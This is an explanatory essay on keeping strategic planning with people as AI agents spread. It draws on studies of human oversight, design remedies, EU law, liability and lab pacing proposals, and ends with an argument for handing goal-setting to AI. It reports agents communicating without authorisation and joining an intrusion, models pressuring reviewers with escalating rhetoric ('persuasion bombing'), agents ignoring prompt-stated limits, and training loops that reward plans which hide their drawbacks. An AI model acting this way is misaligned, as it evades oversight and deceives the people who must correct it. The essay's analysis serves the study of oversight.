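This is a little harsh on the participants, because one of the flawed plans usually worked. The agent paid the credit card bill without help 78% of the time, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The currency task is a fairer test because its plan never worked unless somebody edited it. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, only 11% and 20% of people distrusted it.

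Letting people edit the agent's plans did not improve them on average. Gaole He and colleagues scored plans from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7 when people could edit. Editors improved the currency plan, which then worked 10% to 13% of the time, but they made some good plans worse. When the agent executed the alarm task alone, it succeeded 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% of the time with plans that people could edit. Stepping in during the work helped more in one task, where the agent often picked a holiday itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

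The model is very old now, and most of the flaws were in the format or in missing details, which participants had learned about only in a short tutorial. Participants also had no stake in the tasks beyond a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. The delivery company's owners would probably notice that a plan defeats their company's purpose more easily than a stranger would notice two transactions in one step. But they would have to think of that purpose while reading a plan that is only about punctuality.

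### Good explanations for bad advice

Experiments suggest that a reviewer can become less useful when an agent gives reasons for its plan. Agents usually give reasons, and people who want more oversight often ask for better ones.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, asked 228 people to screen 48 real entries to a competition for ideas in global health. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject each idea, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Across 3,002 decisions, people who saw the recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them. The explanations increased agreement further but did not improve the quality of the decisions.

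An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), found that explanations made no significant difference when the AI recommended rejecting an idea for failing an objective criterion. When the criterion was subjective, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. High-level planning involves many subjective criteria, such as whether serving the villages is worth the delays.

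*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a newer version of the study, explanations led people to reject substantially more ideas that an expert panel wanted to keep. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. The 2025 version was more favourable to explained recommendations, and found that people did better with either kind than with no AI. In all versions, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations.

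"Wrong" advice in this study means advice the panel disagreed with, and the panel could be mistaken about an unusual idea. Hullman (2025) argues that an experiment can show people are biased only if there was a best decision they could have made with the information they had. That best decision is hard to identify for an untested idea in global health.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. A formula determined the correct decision from ratings for education, experience and personality fit, with weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5. The AI never saw personality fit, which had the largest weight. Participants didn't see it either for the first 20 candidates, but they did for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't. For each candidate,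 participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

| What people saw of the AI's reasoning | Agreed with the AI, before they knew personality fit | Agreed with the AI, once they knew it | Accuracy gained from knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| A brief version | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| A long version | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

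People who saw the AI's reasoning deferred to it more, even though they knew it lacked an important fact, so knowing that fact helped them less. The loss was modest, at most 3.2 points out of 18.2, and part of it came from seeing the reasoning having made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when deferring to the AI was sensible. Chen and colleagues gave participants no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't learn that they were deferring too much. Managers making strategic decisions often go years without feedback too.

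This experiment is especially relevant to the argument that people should plan because they know things the agent doesn't. If the delivery agent explains at length why serving the villages is inefficient, the owners may give too little weight to their own reasons for serving them.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) found a similar increase in deference, but no significant change in accuracy. With advice from GPT-4o, 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned above a certain income. Explanations made participants follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

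These results fit together once accuracy is separated from catching mistakes. Suppose an AI system chooses between two options and is right with probability *p*, and a person follows its advice with probability *f*, whether or not it is right. Then

accuracy = *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

If the AI is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7) and an explanation raises the rate at which a person follows its advice (*f*) from 0.8 to 0.9, the person's accuracy rises from 62% to 66%. But the person now overrules only 10% of the AI's mistakes instead of 20%. A company that measured only accuracy would miss this drop and think the explanations had improved its oversight.

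The reviewer's own knowledge probably matters a great deal. The trade publication Digital Health Insights describes a study of skin conditions in which trained clinicians resisted wrong AI explanations much better than lay people did. A clinician who has examined thousands of patients has a firmer opinion to compare with the AI's. Lane and colleagues found that experts were as easily persuaded as everyone else, but they counted anyone affiliated with the competition, such as staff or sponsors, as an expert.

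Arguing with the AI can also backfire. Steven Randazzo, a visiting researcher at Harvard, told MIT Sloan about "persuasion bombing", in which a model challenged by a human checker defends its position with escalating rhetoric until the checker is persuaded or gives in out of exhaustion. If the delivery manager objected to losing the villages, an agent like this might respond with a longer argument about fuel costs.

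### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for failures and take over when one happens. But doing the routine work kept that person skilled and aware of what was going on. As the machine improves, the person gets less practice and becomes less prepared for the rare, difficult cases where they are needed most.

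A manager who has planned the rounds every morning for ten years would see at once how a new plan would affect the villages. After two years of approving the agent's plans, the same manager may no longer remember which villages depend on the company.

People also have less reason to check a machine's work when the machine is better, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which found that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate the people who oversee it. Suppose checking a plan properly takes £2 worth of a reviewer's effort, and the company pays a bonus for each bad plan the reviewer catches. The bonus has to be at least £40 to make checking worthwhile if one plan in 20 is bad, and at least £2,000 if one in 1,000 is.

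Weaker review can still lead to less harm if the agent makes fewer bad plans. If 50 plans in 1,000 are bad and reviewers catch half, 25 get through. If only one plan in 1,000 is bad and reviewers almost never catch it, about one gets through. The company is better off in the second case unless that one plan does more than 25 times as much harm as each of the 25 does on average. That seems unlikely for routing errors, but a plan that permanently closes the village depot could easily do that much harm.

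### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, who had earlier called for a ban on fully autonomous agents, think the irony applies especially to today's agents. With Passi, they argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking results and foreseeing what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Under that load, people fall back on rules of thumb. For example, some experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, so they may check the plan but miss a departure from it.

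These habits make automation bias worse, because people who are tired or overloaded are more likely to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that over time people also lose the skills that good oversight requires. They cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and vigilance. Like Mollick, they worry that beginners may never acquire these skills.

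The evidence is much stronger for tiredness than for lasting loss of skill. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, and the testers may have fully recovered by the next morning. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding, which is also better evidence of tiredness than of lost skill. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at spotting mistakes.

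Managers may lose skill because they stop planning, rather than because they oversee an agent. A manager whose colleague took over the planning would get out of practice too. To separate lasting skill loss from tiredness, researchers could follow managers for a year, with some approving an agent's plans and others still making their own, and then test everyone, well rested, on plans with known flaws. If the approvers did worse, that would be good evidence for lasting skill loss. If they did just as well, tiredness would be the main problem, and that is much easier to fix.

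### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers train models partly on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by whether users approve of their actions. A tired reviewer tends to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer treats each approval as a success, training favours such plans. The next agent then writes plans that are even easier to approve with little scrutiny, and its reviewers become even less careful.

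Suppose the delivery agent can describe the same plan in two ways. In the long version, it states that 1,000 parcels a week will no longer be delivered and lists the villages. In the short version, it promises to "focus on the core service area". If tired managers approve the long version 60% of the time and the short one 90% of the time, a model trained on their approvals will learn to write the short version, even if nobody intends this and the agent has no wish to deceive.

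Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened, but there is evidence for some of its parts. People prefer models that flatter them, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them. An experiment could test the whole loop by training one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then comparing how openly their plans mention the drawbacks.

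Developers also train models on other signals, such as whether code passes its tests, and increasingly on feedback from other AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues see AI feedback as a further loss, because people then correct the models less. But AI feedback would also weaken this loop, because a tired manager's approval would have less influence on training. Tests and AI feedback are probably a better substitute for human approval in coding than in strategy, where there is no test to pass.

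### Will the problem go away?

One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are exaggerated and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because Anthropic's experienced users interrupt their agents more often than beginners do, which suggests that some people learn to supervise. But many have adapted by switching off the approval prompts, which may be sensible when there are hundreds a day but doesn't improve oversight.

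Another objection is that people only need better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that using explanations takes the same attention that agents wear out, and that explanations can make people trust a system too much. The experiments on recommendations support their argument. Tools have done better with single actions. Auto mode caught most of the dangerous commands without adding work for people, and developers who inspect diffs seem to approve more carefully. The argument is therefore strong for plans, where the reviewer has to judge what matters, and weaker for commands that an automated check can recognise as destructive.

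The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on people's preferences can't produce it if the people supplying them are tired. This is a good reason to keep oversight for now. But agents could still improve faster than reviewers get worse, and then less harm would get through each year even with poor review.

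Even a very well-aligned agent would need correcting when the owners know something it hasn't been told, such as a promise they made to the villages when they opened the depot. They can tell the agent about the promise when they read its plan, but only if the plan mentions the villages and they are still reading closely enough to notice.

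## Which designs, laws and agreements could keep planning with people?

Companies can probably do more than lawmakers to keep high-level planning with people, because companies decide who writes the plan and what an agent may change. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have tested few of them on agents' plans. The main European law on human oversight protects people's power to stop an AI system, and its oversight rules don't apply until December 2027. The agreements AI laboratories proposed in 2026 would mostly slow AI development, which would give people more time but wouldn't settle who does the planning.

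### Deciding before the agent does

People who see an AI system's answer before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers record their own view first. The delivery manager might write, "One more van, a two-day window for the villages, and no address dropped." If the agent then proposes dropping the villages, the manager can easily see the conflict. The owners can also later count how often managers gave up their first view.

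Some experimental evidence supports designs that make people think before they accept an AI recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested several such designs, including ones that made people decide first or wait for the advice. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Companies that choose software based on what their managers like would therefore probably not buy it with these designs.

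Deciding first isn't enough. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, everyone decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the AI's reasoning still swayed them. Both experiments used small choices with few possible answers. A strategy has many parts, and a manager whose first view covered only vans would have written nothing about the villages.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent could offer several options before a consequential step, instead of one plan to accept or reject. The delivery agent might offer more vans, a longer delivery window or dropping the villages, and show how many people would lose service under each. Comparing plans takes more thought than clicking "approve". But if the agent decides which options to list, it still has the kind of real authority that Park describes. The company could require one option to keep every address, and hide the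 agent's ranking until the manager has chosen.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch more bad plans when they see several side by side. Researchers could find out by showing half of a group of managers a flawed plan on its own, and the other half the same plan next to two sound ones.

### Limits, and friction that rises with the stakes

A company can also decide in advance which actions the agent needs approval for. The delivery agent could reorder stops but have no way to delete an address or end a lease on its own. Such a limit works best when the booking system withholds the permission, because agents don't always follow limits stated only in a prompt.

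Restricting permissions is ordinary computer security, and it works even when the reviewer is tired, but it blocks only the actions somebody thought to forbid. An agent that can't delete villagers' addresses could still charge £40 to deliver a parcel to a village. Villagers would stop ordering, and the late-delivery rate would improve almost as much as if their addresses had been deleted.

Tomašev and colleagues call an agent's readiness to query doubtful requests "dynamic cognitive friction", and they would match oversight to the stakes. A simple version of such a rule is that the agent should ask whenever

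*pL* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the owners would object, *L* is what they would lose if the agent went ahead anyway, and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes £10 of the manager's time, and *p* is 5%. Changing the order of two stops might cost £20 if it is a mistake, an expected loss of £1, so the agent should just do it. Ending the lease on the village depot might cost £200,000, an expected loss of £10,000, so the agent should ask.

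The agent itself estimates *p* and *L*, so if its objective leaves out the villages, it will also underestimate what the owners would lose by dropping them. It is probably safer for people to list the irreversible actions and to rely on the agent's estimates only for the rest.

Friction matters more when agents pass work to each other. The planning agent might tell a second agent to remove the addresses where deliveries are most often late, and the second might give a third a list of 43 postcodes to delete, which would look like a routine request. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents in such a chain can become "unthinking" routers. They also think people should specify the values wherever success is a matter of preference, which would include deciding how much punctuality to give up to keep serving the villages.

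Their framework is a proposal. Anthropic's finding that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks suggests that models can adjust how often they ask, but complex tasks aren't always consequential, and simple ones, such as deleting 43 postcodes, can be.

### Testing the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The delivery company could occasionally insert a plan that leaves out a village and block anyone from carrying it out. A manager who missed too many of these errors would take a break, change tasks or get more training. Airports similarly add images of weapons to scans of real bags.

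Ten planted errors are enough to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one fairly reliably. Someone who catches 90% of errors will catch at least eight out of ten about 93% of the time, while someone who catches half will do so about 5% of the time. Planting ten errors is practical for daily route changes. But the company may make only four strategic plans a year, so it would have to test managers on strategy in separate exercises. People are usually more careful when they know they are in an exercise.

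Anthropic's experiment with a fake dangerous command shows that planted errors can measure attention, but not that they improve it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could also use to judge performance. Reviewers might get better at spotting planted errors but not real ones.

Another remedy is regular practice without the agent. If managers planned one depot in ten themselves, they could take over if the company had to withdraw the agent, and the company could also compare their results with the agent's. But the company pays for practice every week and sees the benefit only when something goes wrong, so practice is easy to cut. Mitchell and colleagues draw this remedy from research on skill loss under automation. They don't test it on people who supervise agents, and it is unclear how much practice such people need.

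Good reviewers can create a problem of their own, which Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls masking. If reviewers fix an agent's mistakes, the finished work can look fine while the agent gets worse. When the agent gets a share *a* of its plans right and people catch and fix a share *c* of the bad ones, the share that ends up right is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose the delivery agent gets 60 plans in 100 right and the managers fix half of the other 40, so 80 end up right. The next year the agent gets 40 right, but the managers work harder and fix 40 of the 60 bad ones. The owners see 80 good plans in both years and may decide that the agent deserves more authority. Azevedo proposes basing that decision on the agent's plans before anyone corrects them.

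The same model gives the smallest share of plans that people must review to reach a target accuracy. Suppose the target is for 80% of plans to be right after review, and reviewers catch 65% of the mistakes in the plans they check. If the agent is right 55% of the time, people must review about 85% of its plans. If it is right 70% of the time, they must review about half. These results come from theory and simulation, and they assume that every plan is simply right or wrong. That assumption fits strategies less well than it fits simple facts such as postcodes, because a strategy can be partly right.

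Perhaps the simplest of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies is to let only people who don't gain from a plan approve it. If the manager's bonus depends on the late rate, someone else should decide whether to drop the villages.

### Priorities for people, methods for agents

Törnberg (2026) proposes in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that people decide the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods. In science, for example, public bodies would set research goals and reward independently confirmed progress, while agents chose the hypotheses and experiments. The delivery company's owners might ask for 95% of parcels on time, at least two deliveries a week to every village, and no driver working more than ten hours. The agents could then plan however they liked, and someone independent would check all three figures.

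Törnberg thinks both the training of each agent and the rules for groups of agents matter. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had developed shared aims that went beyond their assigned tasks.

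Separating priorities from methods keeps people's attention on what matters to them and still lets a company use agents that plan well, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Dropping the villages is a method of cutting late deliveries, and it also changes what the company is for. Törnberg accepts that rewarding progress towards a goal can encourage narrow optimisation, and wants people to have ways to revise the goals.

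Nobody has tested this division yet. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents. It follows five of the paper's seven principles, but not human direction. The paper proposes experiments in which similar groups of agents work under different rules. These could show whether the agents keep to the goals they are given but, as Törnberg points out, not whether the goals are legitimate.

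### What European law asks of overseers

Most of these designs take time, so a company that adopts them may lose business to one that doesn't. A law can require every company to spend that time. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias.

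High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025). The law probably wouldn't cover the delivery agent when it planned which places to serve, but might if it assigned shifts based on drivers' past behaviour. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 requires something close to the weak form of the thesis, in which a person must be able to stop the system but need not have chosen its strategy.

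These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

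Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Requiring it anyway makes a faulty system look safe. Governments then feel free to adopt the system, and the overseer gets the blame when it fails.

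The later evidence on how often reviewers miss dangerous commands supports the first part of his argument. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision. The second part is harder to test because it depends on what governments and companies would have done without the rule. Some would have used the same system with no way to override it.

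Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. Before giving its agent any authority, the delivery company, though private, could follow the same principle by testing whether its managers notice a plan that abandons customers. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so regulators could also demand evidence that the oversight works. If they instead accept a stop button and the name of a responsible employee, Green's objection will apply in full.

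### Making the company pay

Liability instead makes delegation less profitable when it harms others. In the earlier example of two delivery companies, a company gained 4 by delegating its planning and bore only 3 of the 6 in harm. Suppose whoever bears the other 3 can sue for that amount and wins with probability *p*. The company's expected loss from delegating is then 3 + 3*p*, which exceeds its gain once *p* is above one third. If those harmed could prove their case only one time in ten, a court would have to award them more than three times their loss to make delegating unprofitable.

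A liable company might return to human planning, but it might instead restrict the agent's permissions, buy a better agent or take out insurance, whichever was cheapest. That flexibility helps if the aim is to reduce harm, but it means liability keeps people in charge only where they prevent harm more cheaply than the alternatives. An insurer might at least ask to see how well the company's managers had caught planted errors.

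The villagers would probably win no compensation in court, because a private company can usually stop serving a place without breaking the law. A legal duty to deliver everywhere, like the one many countries impose on their national postal service, would protect them much better, and it would work just as well if an agent did all the planning.

Liability could even make oversight worse if a company could escape it by showing that a person had approved the plan. The company would then have a reason to collect signatures, whether or not anyone had read the plans. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter "liability firebreaks" for tasks that nobody can undo, so that responsibility doesn't pass unnoticed down a chain of agents. These would help only if the person who accepts responsibility has enough time and information to refuse.

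### Asking for a way to slow down

Rivals who would all rather keep human planners could also agree to do so. But if the two delivery companies agreed to this privately, a competition authority might treat it as collusion. The AI laboratories have a similar problem and have asked governments to help, though their proposals concern how fast AI develops rather than how customers use it.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they think no company or country can slow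 down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, which the delivery companies also face.

The letter would help human planning only indirectly. Reece (2026) quotes its argument that society "may need the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight. Extra time is useful if people use it to improve oversight, but a two-year delay in the next generation of models would not stop the delivery company from handing its planning to an existing agent.

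The letter also sets no specific limit. According to Fortune (2026), it states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress, which would include tools for detecting breaches of a limit. A common objection to slowing down is that Chinese laboratories would catch up. An international effort would answer this objection only if China joined and others could verify that it complied.

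### Amodei's speed limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he proposed five principles for legislation.

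*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposed law under which companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

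The limit on self-improvement comes closest to protecting human planning. It targets full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

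Suppose a laboratory finishes such a model every 180 days. With a 14-day wait, each model can still work on its successor for 92% of that time, and with a 90-day wait, for half of it. The wait gives people time to examine a model but doesn't require them to plan the research, so agents could choose every experiment once it was over. The government's power to block a model is similar to the weak form of the thesis, because officials could stop work whose aims they had not chosen.

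Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not how the company uses it internally, so detecting breaches would depend heavily on evaluators inside the company. Anthropic has already begun working with some such evaluators. A company could also avoid the wait without breaking the rule, because the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Ten successive improvements of 3% each would compound to 34%, but each might be too small to count.

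Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any regulation Congress passes.

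In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection to the September essay. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei partly answers this in his later essay by calling for binding law and warning against trusting companies to regulate themselves. But a leading company could still benefit from rules that slow down its competitors.

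### A limit measured in perplexity

Limiting the industry's progress requires a way to measure it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

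OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. The model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a lower value means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37% and 47% for the correct fragment.

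Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. He also argued that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards high-scoring outputs, and that this could be more dangerous. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 gained so much from its later training.

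Kaplan's example is a serious problem for the yardstick, because o1 could stay within the same limit as GPT-4o despite being much more capable. Rewarding high scores can also teach a model to neglect whatever the score doesn't measure. A limit on both perplexity and results on later capability tests would be harder to evade, though companies would have to agree on the tests.

Breaches would be hard to detect. A company could make its model seem less capable by measuring the model's loss on code that was harder to predict. An outside body could prevent this by testing every model on the same secret text. But Altman and Brockman don't specify who would check, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Kaplan's reply does call for outside evaluators.

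The proposal's limits are meant to keep humans in control, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. That limit would protect people's ability to notice and stop a bad plan. But companies could still hand all of their planning to any model below the limit, so people could lose the habit of making plans.

### Human involvement in military decisions

The reported understanding between the United States and China is about human decisions, not the pace of AI development. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned this. China's account was that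 the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

The wording leaves open how much people would decide. A general who chooses a campaign's aims is involved, but so is an officer who has eight hours to approve 480 targets that an AI system selected. The officer has one minute for each target and probably little real authority over any of them. An agreement that protected human planning would have to specify which decisions people make and how much time and information they need.

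Neither side could easily check that the other kept such an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from the outside. The two missiles had different warheads, so the inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each emitted. There is no comparable measurement for AI systems, and methods for examining a model's inner workings don't yet give evidence that experts would all accept. A log could show that an officer had approved a strike, but not whether the officer had thought about it.

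Neither government opposes the principle in public, but the value of speed in war gives both a reason to interpret it loosely.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and point instead to measures that build confidence through openness. The two countries have set up one such measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. During a crisis, the hotline would let one government ask the other whether a person had ordered an attack, though it can't reveal a secret breach.

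## When would it be better to let AI systems set the goals?

Letting AI systems set the goals would be better if they judged what matters better than people do, and if people could take the decision back when the systems judged badly. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI systems will eventually judge so much better that people should give them most high-stakes decisions. Current systems often match or beat experts at problems with checkable answers, and sometimes at working out how to pursue a given aim, but they seem worse than people at judging which aims are worth pursuing.

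### The case for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, expects AI systems to make better decisions than people for three reasons. Developers can train them to be compassionate and honest, whereas people were shaped by evolution, which does not select for morality as such. They will become far more intelligent than people. They can decide quickly, which matters if technology starts to change faster than governments can deliberate.

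The more radical claim is that human control preserves human mistakes. Nearly every past society practised oppressive discrimination, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no serious moral errors. For example, people today may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and may later mistreat AI systems that can feel.

Suppose the delivery company's owners love the villages but have never thought about their drivers, who work fourteen-hour shifts to reach those villages in winter. An agent that pursued the owners' values would keep the vans running, while one that considered what the company ought to do might cut the winter rounds. The owners would regard that cut as value drift, though the drivers would consider it an improvement.

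Bentham's Bulldog doubts that having the agent advise the owners would be enough. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. People also correct the errors they least mind correcting, so they most resist advice about the errors that remain. Giving people a veto has a similar problem, since Magnus Carlsen would play worse chess if a beginner could veto his moves.

This is a good argument against vetoing individual moves, but a weaker one against vetoing aims. Carlsen is better than the beginner at chess, but that doesn't settle whether he should bet his house on the game. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that a sufficiently wise AI system would be better at that question too. The disagreement then depends on whether such wisdom exists and whether people could recognise it.

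Keeping people in charge wouldn't preserve today's values. Values change over long periods, and without a deliberate effort, those that spread most easily will survive. Preventing this would mean locking in current values, which would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on everyone since. Bentham's Bulldog would therefore hand control to reflective AI systems, ones that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. The argument is a serious challenge to anyone who favors human planning as a way to prevent value drift.

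Letting AI systems set the goals would reduce people's say over their future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to elected representatives, and that each generation eventually hands power to the next. On some views, democracy is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system and let AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

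The case for letting AI systems set the goals depends heavily on the stakes. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world guided by a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that the world people would create by default would have less than a tenth of that. If the best world scores 100, the default scores less than 1. Even a 2% chance of the best world would then justify handing over, as long as the other outcomes were no worse than worthless. But the other outcomes could be worse than that. If they scored −2, handing over would have an expected value of 0.04 (0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 2), and the default could easily be better.

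Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing over goal-setting only once people have strong evidence that the AI systems are not secretly pursuing other aims. The systems should also be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want, and intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. Finally, they should have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. Every business that agents ran in Andon Labs' short December trial lost money, so current agents don't seem to have met this last condition.

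### Who decides that the reflection went well?

Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and building tests to check whether AI systems are good enough at philosophy. People would then ask the systems whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, the systems would follow them. If not, they would decide as a kind of parliament, with seats for each moral theory in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection.

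Philosophers can judge an AI system's moral reasoning only by their own. They would probably mark down a system that was right about something nearly all philosophers get wrong, and they might mark up one that was wrong but very persuasive, much as the reviewers in earlier experiments followed an AI's advice more often when it came with reasons. A beginner can recognise a great chess player by their wins, without understanding the moves, but ethics has no result that everyone accepts as a win.

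People sometimes recognise moral progress after the fact. If an AI system repeatedly reached unpopular conclusions that people accepted after years of argument, that would be some evidence of good judgement. But this evidence would take a long time to collect, and people might have come to agree only because the system had influenced them.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests letting AI systems act only when systems from several companies agree on a plan. This would make it harder for one company to use its system to seize power. It would also catch many mistakes if the systems made them independently. Three systems that are each wrong a fifth of the time would then all be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. But developers train their models on much of the same text and copy each other's methods. If the systems shared all their mistakes, they would all be wrong a fifth of the time, and their agreement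 would make people more confident in the error.

### Could people take the decision back?

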